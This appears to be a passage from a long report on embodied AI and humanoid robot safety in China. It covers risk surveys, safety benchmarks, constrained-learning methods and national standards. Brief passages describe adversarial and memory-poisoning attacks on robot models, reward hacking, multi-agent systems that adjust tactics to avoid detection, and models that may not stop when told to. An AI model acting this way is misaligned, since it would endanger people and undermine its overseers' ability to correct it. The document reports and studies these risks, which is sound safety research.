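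The difficulty of testing may help explain the contrast. A laboratory can attack a model on stored images or in a simulator and measure how often the attack works, but it cannot wait for injuries to learn how often a humanoid crushes a hand. Li and colleagues add that simulators reproduce physical contact, human behaviour and rare failures poorly. Attack papers may therefore be numerous partly because they are easier to produce, so their number may not reflect which dangers researchers consider greatest.

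### Failures that cross from software to hardware

Feng and colleagues, whose survey appeared online in September 2026, divide a robot by its technology instead of its abilities. Their four layers are the physical parts, the operating software that connects them, the algorithms that make decisions, and the cloud services that supply data and updates. They mainly examine how a problem in one layer causes harm in another. For example, a faulty update could leave a robot's hardware untouched but change how its model behaves months later.

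The surveys define safety as a system's ability to remain controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned during random faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and model errors. Recoverability is a separate criterion because a robot often cannot undo a physical action. A test that resets the simulator after every failure measures how well a robot prevents a spill, but not how well it responds to one.

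The survey also describes how robot safety has expanded in three stages. Engineers first tried to prevent injuries from broken parts, then limited the force of contact between robots and people, and now also face dangers that come from a robot's own decisions. Each stage adds to the earlier ones, so a humanoid with excellent judgement still needs a working brake.

Feng and colleagues recommend that a large language model running a robot never control the motors directly. It should propose a plan, which independent software then checks against physical limits. They call part of this "action-feasibility alignment", and it closely resembles the Xiuhu participants' wish to align robots with physics as well as values. They also propose measuring alignment by how often a robot completes its tasks under a reward system designed around people. This is less convincing, because a robot could score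 well and still have learned an aim its testers had missed.

The survey in *Machine Intelligence Research* covers the models that connect images, language and movement. According to TranSpread, its main conclusion is that no single filter can protect a robot, because errors can enter anywhere between the sensor and the motor. The survey also discusses fairness, privacy and environmental sustainability, and calls for robots to recognise when they are uncertain and fall back to a safe action. Ma and colleagues reach a similar view through a different argument. According to Li and colleagues' summary, they blame a robot's failures on mismatches between the parts of the whole system. They argue against explaining these failures only through flaws in language models or only through the flaws of older computer-controlled machinery.

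The survey by Wang and colleagues is broader still. It covers the technologies that make embodied AI possible, then security and privacy, and finally future trends. Security is one of three main subjects, so counting the whole survey as safety research would be misleading.

### Counting the sources of harm

The table groups the dangers each survey lists by where the harm starts. The row for Feng and colleagues counts the headings about risks, excluding introductions and headings about protection. The row for the *Machine Intelligence Research* survey is rougher because it counts the groups of defences in the press release.

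| Survey and items counted | Attacker | Malfunction | Unfamiliar conditions | The model's own goals or decisions | Mixed or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues: 11 vulnerabilities | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues: 13 threats in their summary | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| TranSpread: 6 groups of defences | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Feng and colleagues: 13 hardware risks | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
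| Feng and colleagues: 12 software risks | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Li and colleagues call nine of their 13 threats attacks, but 11 would also be a reasonable count, because two of the other four, the poisoning and leaking of a robot's memory, usually involve an attacker too. Of Feng and colleagues' 25 headings, 19 concern attackers.

Xing and colleagues have the most even list, which includes wear in mechanical parts, misunderstood instructions and robots that perform poorly in unfamiliar places. Their examples include a worker's death at a Volkswagen plant and mechanical faults in surgical robots that forced doctors to switch to open surgery. The survey follows this list with a long chapter on attacks, and counting that chapter instead would make it look much like the later surveys. The difference between the lists therefore doesn't show that researchers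 have since lost interest in accidents.

Xing and colleagues' vocabulary may have spread. A Chinese-language survey by Dong and colleagues cites them and also uses "endogenous" for failures inside the system, not for a model's values.

Most entries in the column for the model's own goals or decisions describe mistakes, such as misunderstanding an instruction, in which the robot still has the goal its owner gave it. The only heading in the table that deals directly with goals is from Feng and colleagues' chapter on planning, and it covers reward hacking, in which a system learns to collect its reward without doing what people wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for every mess it removes might learn to make new ones. Li and colleagues say at the start of their own planning chapter that they will cover reward hacking, but none of the chapter's sections does.

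The survey has a section on self-evolving systems, including robots that change themselves. It reports that a model trained on its own output can become less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and that accumulated experience can override its original limits. Elsewhere, the survey discusses AI agents that cooperate to cause harm and adjust their tactics to avoid detection. These concerns about a model's own behaviour take up a few paragraphs of a very long survey.

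### When an attack has no attacker

The counts overstate these surveys' concern with security because their authors often classify accidents as attacks. Li and colleagues list 13 studies as attacks on a robot's cognition, but four involve no attacker. Two of these cover model hallucinations, one covers small prediction errors that build up, and one covers coping with changed conditions. Their table of attacks on agentic systems even includes robots that teach themselves new skills.

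The survey lists 16 methods for defending cameras against adversarial inputs, four of which help a robot see through fog or haze. In its chapter on 3D perception, "adversarial training" explicitly includes training on bad weather. The reason seems to be practical, since the same method can prepare a model for both attacks and bad weather.

*Safety of Embodied Navigation* makes the reasoning explicit. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) is a survey of robots that find their way around, and it defines safety as the ability to withstand disturbances. Suppose that V is what the camera should see and δ is a small disturbance. The robot then receives

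V′ = V + δ

and the danger is that it will choose a different command, c′, instead of the correct one, c. Nothing in this definition depends on who or what caused δ. It could be a printed pattern or the evening sun, and the survey does in fact count lighting conditions among "physical attacks".

Feng and colleagues separate the causes more carefully. All three of their main examples of harm spreading between layers begin with an attack, but they later explain how fog, worn parts or lost messages could have the same result. They also deliberately left out general alignment theory and the mechanical reliability of robots, which lowers the counts for the model's goals and for malfunction before any sorting begins.

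This literature's papers and vocabulary are therefore mainly about security, though many of the defences would also help with accidents. The literature leaves out dangers in which nothing disturbs the robot's input. A definition based on the input disturbance δ does not cover a robot that sees perfectly well but has learned the wrong goal, or one that follows a correct plan and traps someone's fingers.

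Researchers nevertheless include alignment when they describe the field. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the research as scattered across alignment, robot learning, the safety of autonomous systems and attacks on machine learning.

### How Chinese the emphasis is

If the focus on attackers came from Chinese institutions, it should be stronger in surveys with fewer foreign authors, but the difference is slight. Attackers account for 76 per cent of the headings counted in the Feng survey, where about a tenth of the authors work abroad, and 69 per cent of the threats in the Fudan-led one, where over a quarter do. Ma and colleagues, who all work in Shandong, chose four keywords for their survey, all containing the word "security". With so few surveys and some shared authors, this test is too weak to show a national pattern.

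The surveys also draw on international sources. Feng and colleagues base their method partly on frameworks from the American standards institute NIST, and their account of robot safety on international standards. Li and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report*, an index from the Future of Life Institute and an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Many of the attacks that both surveys describe come from American laboratories. Dong and colleagues, who write in Chinese, also cite Alan Turing and American work on language models for robots alongside Chinese research.

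Feng and colleagues combine safety and security for an engineering reason, which is that interference with a laser scanner can cause the same collision as a chance reflection. They support this with an international technical report on AI and functional safety, and a German or American engineer could make the same case. They mention the word *anquan*, but it does not explain why the surveys combine safety and security.

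Foreign co-authors also make it harder to treat the Fudan survey as a Chinese view. Nobody outside the team can tell whether a researcher in Melbourne or Singapore shaped the survey's categories, wrote one section or only commented on a draft. Several of the co-authors abroad have Chinese names, but a name is not evidence of nationality, training or political outlook. The title page does show who organised the work, so it is safer to describe the survey by its organisers than by the supposed views of a country.

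English-language surveys may also leave out the most distinctively Chinese parts of the discussion. Neither Li and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues call for domestic hardware and software, as Xiuhu does. Feng and colleagues do warn about tampered chips, and they advise using vetted suppliers and recording where parts come from. They also say that no earlier survey had rigorously covered all four of their layers, although in their own comparison table they credit a Chinese-language article by Xu Wenyuan and colleagues with doing so. A reader who relied only on the English surveys would miss that article, which deals with governance as well as technology.

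## Experiments and safety tests by Chinese laboratories

The surveys mostly cover attacks, but many of the safety tests from Chinese laboratories involve no attacker. Most of these tests measure whether a robot refuses a harmful order, notices a hazard that nobody mentioned, or stays within physical limits while it works. A robot can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, it may refuse to hand a knife to a baby but still knock a kettle off the table.

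### Refusing harmful orders

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was one of the earliest interactive tests. It gave language-model agents 750 household tasks in a simulator, 450 of them hazardous. The hazards fall into ten types, five of harm to people and five of harm to property. The other 300 tasks are harmless counterparts of similar length, which help to show whether an agent fails a dangerous task out of caution or because it plans poorly.

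The researchers tested nine agent designs, all running on GPT-4, and gave them no instructions about safety. On the 300 tasks that spelled out a dangerous action, the best design refused 10 per cent and six designs refused none. The agents refused more often when the order was vague. The best design refused 19 per cent of orders in their most concrete form, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on, but 48 per cent in their most abstract form, such as harming property. The agents apparently recognised alarming words more easily than dangerous actions.

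Yin and colleagues also estimated how often agents failed dangerous tasks on purpose. If an agent completes 80 per cent of the harmless tasks it accepts and 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, the 20-point gap counts as deliberate failure, assuming the two sets are equally hard. Its 20 per cent failure rate on harmless tasks counts as poor planning. Refusals and deliberate failures stayed below 23 per cent for every design. Poor planning prevented more harm than caution did, so an equally cautious agent that planned better would have been more dangerous.

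The tests used models from 2024, but switching models made little difference at the time. Having GPT-4 inspect each step of a plan before the robot carried it out didn't solve the problem either, because it blocked only some dangerous actions and also stopped many harmless tasks.

Another approach is to catch a harmful order before the robot plans anything. *Advancing Embodied Agent Security* (2025), an IJCAI conference paper, presents a filter of this kind and a set of drone instructions for training and testing it. The harmful instructions cover seven categories, including violence, invasion of privacy and deliberately hitting an obstacle. The filter examines the language model's internal activity as it processes an order. It separates the order from the standing instructions that tell the model what kind of machine it controls, because those instructions vary between robots and can cause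 a filter to make mistakes.

The filter classified 94.58 per cent of instructions correctly on average and took 0.002 seconds for each, which is fast enough for a drone in flight. But a filter that checks only the instruction would allow "close the microwave" when a cat is sitting in the path of the door. Researchers have also shown, in simulation and on real robots, that attackers can manipulate language-model agents into dangerous actions.

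### Noticing hazards that nobody mentions

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EARBench*, tested whether models notice dangers in their surroundings. The team came from the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, Tencent and a university in Nanjing, and it automated the whole test:

1. A language model writes a safety tip for a setting such as a kitchen, for example that metal does not belong in a microwave.
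2. A language model then describes a scene and an order that could lead a robot to ignore the tip.
3. The model under test writes a plan for carrying out the order.
4. A language model acting as judge compares the plan with the tip and decides whether the plan is risky.

The test has 2,636 cases in seven kinds of setting, including homes, hospitals and factories. Half describe the scene in words and half show a picture. On average, 95.75 per cent of the models' plans contained the risk being tested. GPT-4o's rate was 94.03 per cent, and the best model's was 93.67 per cent. Most plans were otherwise workable. Zhu and colleagues added safety advice to the prompt in two ways, which improved the results by an average of 4 and 14 per cent respectively.

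Every case contained a trap and no robot moved, so the 95.75 per cent figure is not an accident rate. The judge was also given the hazard to look for, while the model under test was not. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.85 with this information and 0.48 without it.

*IS-Bench* (2025), co-authored by Jing Shao of Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers hazards that arise while a robot is working. A robot that lights a burner to cook, for example, has to turn it off afterwards. A plan passes only if it achieves the goal and meets every safety condition that comes up along the way, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything.

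Some of the newest scores for Chinese models come from a German laboratory. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put twelve general-purpose models in control of a simulated robot arm in 91 dangerous household scenes, including one with a cat and a microwave. They asked each model whether the order it was given was risky, and separately told it to carry the order out. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so the right response was to refuse. The table shows results for seven of the models.

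| Model | Called the order risky | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (China) | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (China) | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna (US) | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (US) | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (US) | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (US) | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |

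In the remaining runs the robot failed. Qwen3-VL failed 94 per cent of the time, so its low harm rate does not show that it was cautious. Kimi and DeepSeek recognised most of the dangers when asked, but caused harm in about two thirds of their runs. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, did nearly as badly, so the weakness is not specific to Chinese models.

In about half of the harmful runs across all twelve models, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings raised refusals from 27 to 37 per cent. The models seem to have had the knowledge without always using it while acting. Tests that grade written answers, such as Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests, can miss this problem.

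### Matching dangerous tasks with harmless ones

A clumsy robot can look safe because it fails at dangerous tasks. To account for this, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Fudan University, paired each dangerous task with harmless ones that need similar movements. For example, a robot might hand a baby a toy or a knife, or push an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. The researchers also recorded how close the robot came to causing harm, so a robot that fumbled at the last moment was not counted as cautious.

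Researchers tested four vision-language-action models. After training on harmless tasks alone, the strongest model completed 36 per cent of the harmless tasks and 33 per cent of the dangerous ones in simulation. In 61 per cent of the dangerous tasks, it reached the point where harm was imminent. Its success rates on both kinds of task had risen together during training, so training had made it more capable without making it more likely to avoid harm.

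Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and withdraws. This cut dangerous completions to 4 per cent without changing the success rate on harmless tasks. Most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that were hard to tell apart, such as handing different objects to a baby. The robot may have learned what forbidden scenes look like without learning why they are dangerous.

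They also tried leaving the robot's model unchanged and having a separate Chinese model, Qwen3-VL-32B, stop risky actions. It caught every fire and electrical hazard but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away someone's valuables. It also raised a false alarm in a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category.

### SafeVLA and constrained learning

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University tried to build physical safety into the training itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used constrained learning, in which a robot earns rewards for its task but must keep the cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Yang defines endogenous safety as following human values, but the unsafe events in this study are physical ones. The method has four steps:

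1. The researchers define unsafe events, such as bumping into an obstacle that has gone out of view, disturbing fragile objects near the target or touching a lit stove.
2. They place the robot in simulated homes that contain these dangers, drawn from a collection of 150,000 scenes, and ask it to find or fetch objects.
3. Each violation adds 1 to the cost. Training adjusts the model to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average cost below the limit.
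4. They test the trained model in new scenes, with different colours and lighting, and on tasks it cannot complete.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢₜ] ≤ bᵢ for every type of violation i

- π is the policy, the rule by which the model chooses its movements from what it senses and the instruction it receives.
- rₜ is the reward at step t for carrying out the instruction.
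- cᵢₜ is the cost of violation type i at step t, usually 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.
- bᵢ is the limit on that cost.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.
- Σ adds up the steps of one attempt, and E averages over many attempts.

As an invented example, suppose a robot can fetch a cup in three ways, the cost limit is 2, and all steps count equally.

| Behaviour | Average reward | Average cost |
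|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 6 |
| Move carefully | 9 | 2 |
| Barely move | 5 | 0 |

Rushing earns the most reward but exceeds the cost limit. The best behaviour within the limit is moving carefully, which earns more than barely moving. Training can find this solution by scoring each behaviour as reward − λ × (cost − limit), where λ sets how heavily cost above the limit is penalised. If λ is 0.1, rushing scores 9.6 and moving carefully scores 9, so the robot rushes. This exceeds the limit, so the training raises λ. At 0.5, moving carefully still scores 9, while rushing scores 8 and barely moving scores 6, so the robot moves carefully. Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting λ during training worked better than using fixed penalties, which researchers have to guess in advance.

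The next table compares their results with those of FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for success at the task.

| Task | Cost with FLaRe | Cost with SafeVLA | Success with FLaRe | Success with SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.36 | 1.85 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.08 | 0.37 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and fetch an object | 43.36 | 8.08 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The total penalty for unsafe behaviour across the three tasks fell by 83.58 per cent, while average success rose from 78 to 81 per cent. This is strong evidence that, in simulation, a robot can become much safer without becoming worse at its tasks.

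The limit still permits violations. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20 per cent of FLaRe's violations, or about 2.3 per attempt at finding an object. It applies to an average, so nine clean attempts and one with 20 violations would satisfy a limit of 2. The researchers did check for rare disasters and found that the worst attempts were a thirty-fifth as severe as FLaRe's. But unfamiliar colours raised the average for fetching an object to about 15 violations. Bumping a door also counts the same as touching a lit stove.

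Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA's kind of training for treating safety as a soft goal and not enforcing any boundary while the robot is moving, and proposes a separate layer of constraints. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a method that estimates where the robot can operate safely and trains it to recover when it gets close to the edge. Across five benchmarks, the method's penalty score for unsafe behaviour was on average 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

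### Near misses and unsafe successes

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, counts near misses as well as violations. Its 66 simulated tasks set limits on force, distance from hot objects and obstacles, the gap between a robot's two arms, and the order of steps. Each limit has a warning zone. If a robot must stay at least 5 centimetres from a hot pan and the warning zone extends another 5, a hand 8 centimetres away breaks no rule but adds a penalty, which grows as the hand gets closer and stays longer.

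Lyu and colleagues also classify both successes and failures as safe or unsafe. Even the strongest models often completed tasks unsafely, and weaker models' failures tended to be unsafe. Changes to the layout or the camera image reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instructions did. These results support the Xiuhu participants' view that a robot needs to be aligned with physics as well as with human values.

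*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has five groups of tasks. Four cover physical skills, such as reaching around a person's hand, and the fifth covers dangerous orders. The team also produced 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for training. More varied training led to safer movements, but the robots still had trouble completing tasks. Co-author Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua dean, also signed the Venice statement on catastrophic AI risk, so researchers can work on everyday collisions and still take an interest in larger dangers.

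Chang and colleagues included a model with this safety training in their household test. The model had practised avoiding collisions, but it never refused a dangerous task, and it caused harm in 20.9 per cent of runs, compared with 19.0 per cent for the ordinary version.

American researchers have found a similar gap between task success and safety. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which has no connection with the Peking University team despite its name, examined 15 models that completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks. They broke at least one safety limit in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. Some of the limits are strict. For example, pushing a nearby object more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation. A robot's unsafe rate therefore depends heavily on where researchers set the limits, and rates from different benchmarks are not comparable.

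### Whether a robot will stop when asked

None of these tests measures whether a robot lets people stop or correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses what this would require, namely that a system should shut down when people ask it to and should not try to prevent them from asking. In the paper, these requirements depend on the circumstances. This matters for robots because, for example, one carrying a pan of hot oil should probably put it down before switching off.

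Researchers already run tests like this on software agents. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to insert shutdown requests at different points in recorded tasks, including programming work, and see how the agent responds. A similar test for robots would not be hard to design. On the battery line, for example, a worker could tell the humanoid to stop while it was pushing in the connector. Researchers would record how quickly it stopped, whether it left the connector in a safe position and whether it started again without permission.

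Refusing a dangerous order is a different ability from stopping on command. A robot could refuse every dangerous request and still ignore "stop" halfway through a harmless task. SafeVLA's impossible tasks come closer to testing whether a robot will stop. The trained robot tended to search cautiously and then give up, with an average safety cost of 2.20 compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, but nobody had told it to stop.

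Chen and colleagues kept a person with an emergency stop beside their real robot as a precaution, but they did not score the robot's response to the stop. An emergency stop usually works independently of the model, so testing it would show whether the hardware works, but not how the model responds to a spoken correction. The German and American benchmarks have the same omission.

### From the simulator to a real robot

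Zhang and colleagues tried one SafeVLA task, picking up an object, on a real two-armed robot. To make the transfer from simulation work, they had to use other software to turn noisy camera images into estimates of where objects were, and adjust the simulator to match the robot's movements. The model avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, which shows that transfer is possible. The main text gives no success or violation rates, so it is unclear how reliable the transfer is.

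The Fudan study provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues ran five groups of tasks on a real robot arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. After training on harmless tasks alone, the robot completed 46.0 per cent of the harmless tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. In the group that involved handing objects to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed 89 per cent of the harmless tasks and 82 per cent of the dangerous ones. Training with examples of refusal reduced dangerous completions across the five groups to 0.4 per cent, and success at harmless tasks rose slightly.

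The pattern matched the simulation, although the numbers differed. The arm worked in a small, calibrated area, however, and the starting positions varied by only about 5 centimetres. A humanoid walking through an unfamiliar kitchen would face many situations that neither experiment covered.

Simulators also simplify harm. Chang and colleagues' simulator has no heat, fire or breakage, so "harm" means a dangerous arrangement of objects, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Yin and colleagues used a simulator that cannot represent a wet object, so they had a language model judge whether some plans would work. Simulations can therefore show that one training method is safer than another, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many people a robot will injure.

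### What accidents could show

Accident records would be a useful check on these tests, but humanoid robots have little operating history, and the accidents that Xing and colleagues cite involved industrial and surgical robots.

A video of a humanoid moving violently can show that a danger is real, but usually not whether the model, a motor failure or a remote operator's mistake caused the movement. Investigators would need the robot's logs and the operator's commands to identify the cause. To calculate an accident rate, they would also need to know how many hours similar robots had worked without injuring anyone. Outsiders may not get that information soon because shared accident reporting is still underdeveloped.

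## Technical standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI

Chinese standards bodies published at least 13 standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI in 2026. Most describe how well a robot should see, walk and grip, or how developers should train and test it. None is binding in itself. MIIT first proposed mandatory standards for humanoids in December, including one each on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethics.

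### The standard system of February 2026

HEIS, MIIT's committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, released its standard system on 28 February 2026. The system, which China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) calls a "top-level framework", sets out which standards the industry needs and how they fit together. Manufacturers cannot comply with it until the individual standards are written. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped develop the system, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026).

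The table lists the system's six parts, as China Central Television's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) describes them. For each part, the last column adds a question about the battery line that its standards could answer.

| Part | What it covers | On the battery line |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and common | General rules for the whole field | What counts as a successful connection? |
| Brain-like and intelligent computing | The "brain" and "cerebellum", their data, training and deployment | How should developers label the training data? |
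| Limbs and components | Torso, arms, legs, hands, sensors, motors | Will another firm's hand fit this arm? |
| Complete machines and systems | The whole robot and its software | How fast does a plan become a movement? |
| Applications | Development, operation and maintenance in particular settings | How many packs must the robot test in an hour? |
| Safety and ethics | Safety and compliance throughout the robot's life | What happens when a worker presses stop? |

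Robotics & Automation News (2026) gives the fullest account of the safety part, which includes emergency stops, force limits and protection against overheating batteries. A robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation should enter a "minimum risk condition", for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. The safety part also covers when a robot may decide for itself and when a person must step in.

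The magazine says the system already mandates these, which overstates HEIS's progress. In August, Yin Chengxin of the HEIS secretariat told 杨 (2026), a reporter for 中国电子报, that in mid-July the committee had presented its research on a framework for safety standards. Five months after the release, the committee was still working out how to organise those standards.

Yin said the framework would combine "active" and "passive" safety. Car makers use these terms for preventing a crash and for protecting people when one happens. In a humanoid, active safety might mean noticing a hand in the way and stopping, and passive safety padding on the arm. The framework is to cover development, training, deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement.

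### A common test for embodied AI

CAICT drafted China's first industry standard for embodied AI, YD/T 6770—2026, with more than 40 other organisations, and it took effect on 1 June (CGTN, 2026; Science and Technology Daily, *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released*, 2026). The standard sets out how to test embodied AI in simulators and in the real world. It covers setting up the environment, building a library of tasks, running the test and calculating the results (郭, *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*, 2026).

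Such a standard makes test results from different companies comparable. Without it, if one company reports that its robot picks up 95 per cent of cups and another reports 85 per cent, the first may have used easier cups. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, told 郭 that a shared measure would help developers abandon unpromising methods early and help customers choose products. Zhu Jie, a vice-president of the robot maker AgiBot, expected it to cut development costs.

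None of these accounts mentions a safety score. If there is none, that is a serious omission, because the Institute of Automation found in its tests that even strong models often completed tasks unsafely. Under a score that counted only finished tasks, a robot that struck a worker's arm on its way to the battery pack would still pass. Laboratories could measure safety by recording collisions and excessive force during the same tasks.

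### An identity number for every robot

Another standard, published shortly before June, covers humanoid robots from manufacture to disposal and gives each one a unique identity number that nobody can change. Yu Xiuming, a vice-president of CESI, explained the reasons to Guo (郭), naming three hazards: battery charging, collisions with the robot's limbs and loss of control during autonomous operation. Yu added that makers, sellers and users could blame one another after an accident because nobody had clearly divided their responsibilities.

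HEIS also led work on a management platform for these records, which Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes. The platform tracks each robot through development, manufacture, market approval, sale, repair, retirement and recycling. By August more than 28,000 humanoids had identity numbers, according to the same issue of 中国电子报 that carried Yin's interview. That is more than China's entire output in 2025, even by 郭's figure of about 17,000, which is higher than MERICS's.

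An identity number helps mainly after something has gone wrong. If the battery-line robot burned a worker, investigators could use the number to look up who made the robot and who last repaired it, but not why it moved as it did. The number would be more useful alongside the accident database that Yin said HEIS intends to build.

### MIIT's draft guideline

On 24 August MIIT announced a draft guideline that would turn much of the HEIS plan into ministry policy. It calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. 新华网's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026) lists the same six areas as the February system. If the 13 standards published in 2026 count towards the target, the drafters have to finish about 87 more in two years.

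The draft proposes a method for grading what humanoids can do, and rules for defining, coding and recognising their identity numbers. It also calls for ethical limits on research and use, and for assessments of the robots' effects on society. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) concludes that the draft places safety and ethics alongside performance and commercialisation. Neither account mentions a minimum number of safety standards, so the ministry could apparently meet its target of 100 standards with very few on safety.

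Comments closed on 23 September, and MIIT does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Work on individual standards has continued without one. The ministry issued five in November, and HEIS had been preparing others before the draft came out.

### Standards for training data

The National Data Administration oversees China's policy on data as an economic resource. On 10 September its head, Liu Liehong, met research institutes and robot companies, and the agency said it would develop standards for embodied AI data. ChinaTechNews' *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026) reports that seven companies had asked for common standards and public data infrastructure ten days earlier.

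The companies' main difficulty is a shortage of data. CAICT estimates that a general model for robots needs about 10 million hours of real training data, while the world has between 100,000 and 1 million hours of good-quality data. China has more than 70 training grounds where robots record such data, and another 46 are planned or under construction. Without a common format, a company may be unable to use data from another company's robots.

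The reported plan is about supply and compatibility, but data standards could also affect safety. A robot trained only on examples of successful work would learn little about when to stop. A standard could therefore require datasets to include examples of a robot withdrawing from a dangerous task, which worked well in the Fudan study, or at least to label near misses.

MIIT is already active in the same area. One of its November standards, on managing training data for humanoids, covers collection, labelling, quality, storage, sharing and destruction. It also covers security, privacy and records of where the data came from, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). The two agencies will have to avoid giving companies conflicting formats.

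### Grades of ability

MIIT's grading standard, SJ/T 12355—2026, took effect on 16 November. It grades humanoids from L0 to L5 on perception and understanding, decisions and learning, physical performance, and cooperation with people or other machines. An association standard from 2025 used the same four dimensions but only five levels. In that version, an L3 robot could handle certain tasks by itself under supervision, an L4 robot worked independently in defined settings with a person as backup, and an L5 robot needed no human help in any setting.

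These grades are not safety ratings. Robotics & Automation News notes that a slow household robot weighing 10 kilograms and an industrial humanoid able to lift 50 kilograms could both be L5. It proposes a second scale for how much harm a robot could do, with stricter requirements, such as duplicate emergency stops, for robots near the top of both scales. It doubts that any manufacturer would voluntarily accept a public harm rating, because the rating would frighten buyers.

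The second scale would be valuable because ability and danger can rise together, as they did in the Fudan study. The 2025 standard included a "universal safety baseline", but a baseline only separates acceptable robots from unacceptable ones. A hospital choosing between two acceptable robots would also want to know which could do a patient more harm.

### The first national standards

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. The authorities approved five of them for drafting in spring 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). They published all six in October 2026. The five approved in 2025 cover general requirements, perception, planning, movement and object handling. The sixth sets out how to build and use a simulator for testing, so that laboratories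 can reproduce one another's results.

E Lei, whose Beijing robot centre led the drafting of the part on movement, explained some of the figures in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

| Ability | Figure in the standards |
|---|---|
| Updating the robot's sense of its own joints and posture | At least 200 times a second |
| Calculating a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
| Extracting and combining information for decisions | At least 95% accurate |
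| Top stable walking speed on flat ground, carrying nothing | At least 1 metre a second |
| Grasping a rigid object with one arm | At least 90% successful |
| Grasping a soft or fragile object | At least 85% successful |
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 metres a second (recommended) |

E described these figures as minimums and said the drafters set them after repeated discussions with leading manufacturers, start-ups and customers. Some of the figures are low for industrial work. The battery line runs 240 cycles an hour, so a robot that only just met the standard for grasping rigid objects could fail to grasp the connector 24 times an hour, ten times as often as the planning form allows.

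Only the last figure is directly about protecting people. At half a metre a second, about half an adult's strolling pace, a robot that takes one second to notice someone moves 50 centimetres closer in that time. The limit gives people a better chance to get out of the way. But it applies to walking, so a robot standing still could swing its arm much faster and still comply.

### Mandatory standards for humanoids

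All six national standards are voluntary, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026). CAICT's testing standard and MIIT's five November standards are also voluntary, since their codes all contain "/T", which marks a recommended standard. The life-cycle standard uses "must" for identity numbers, but Yu described it as reference and guidance for companies, users and regulators.

This may soon change, because on 2 December MIIT (工业和信息化部) published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice proposing nine mandatory national standards. Public comment was open from 3 to 9 December. At least three of the standards concern humanoids, covering electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design.

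More is known about the ethics standard than about the other two because 新华网's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) lists many of its planned requirements. A humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot and get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would need a single control that turns off its emotional mode, and its makers could not design it to make users emotionally dependent. Each robot would also carry a unique code that nobody could alter.

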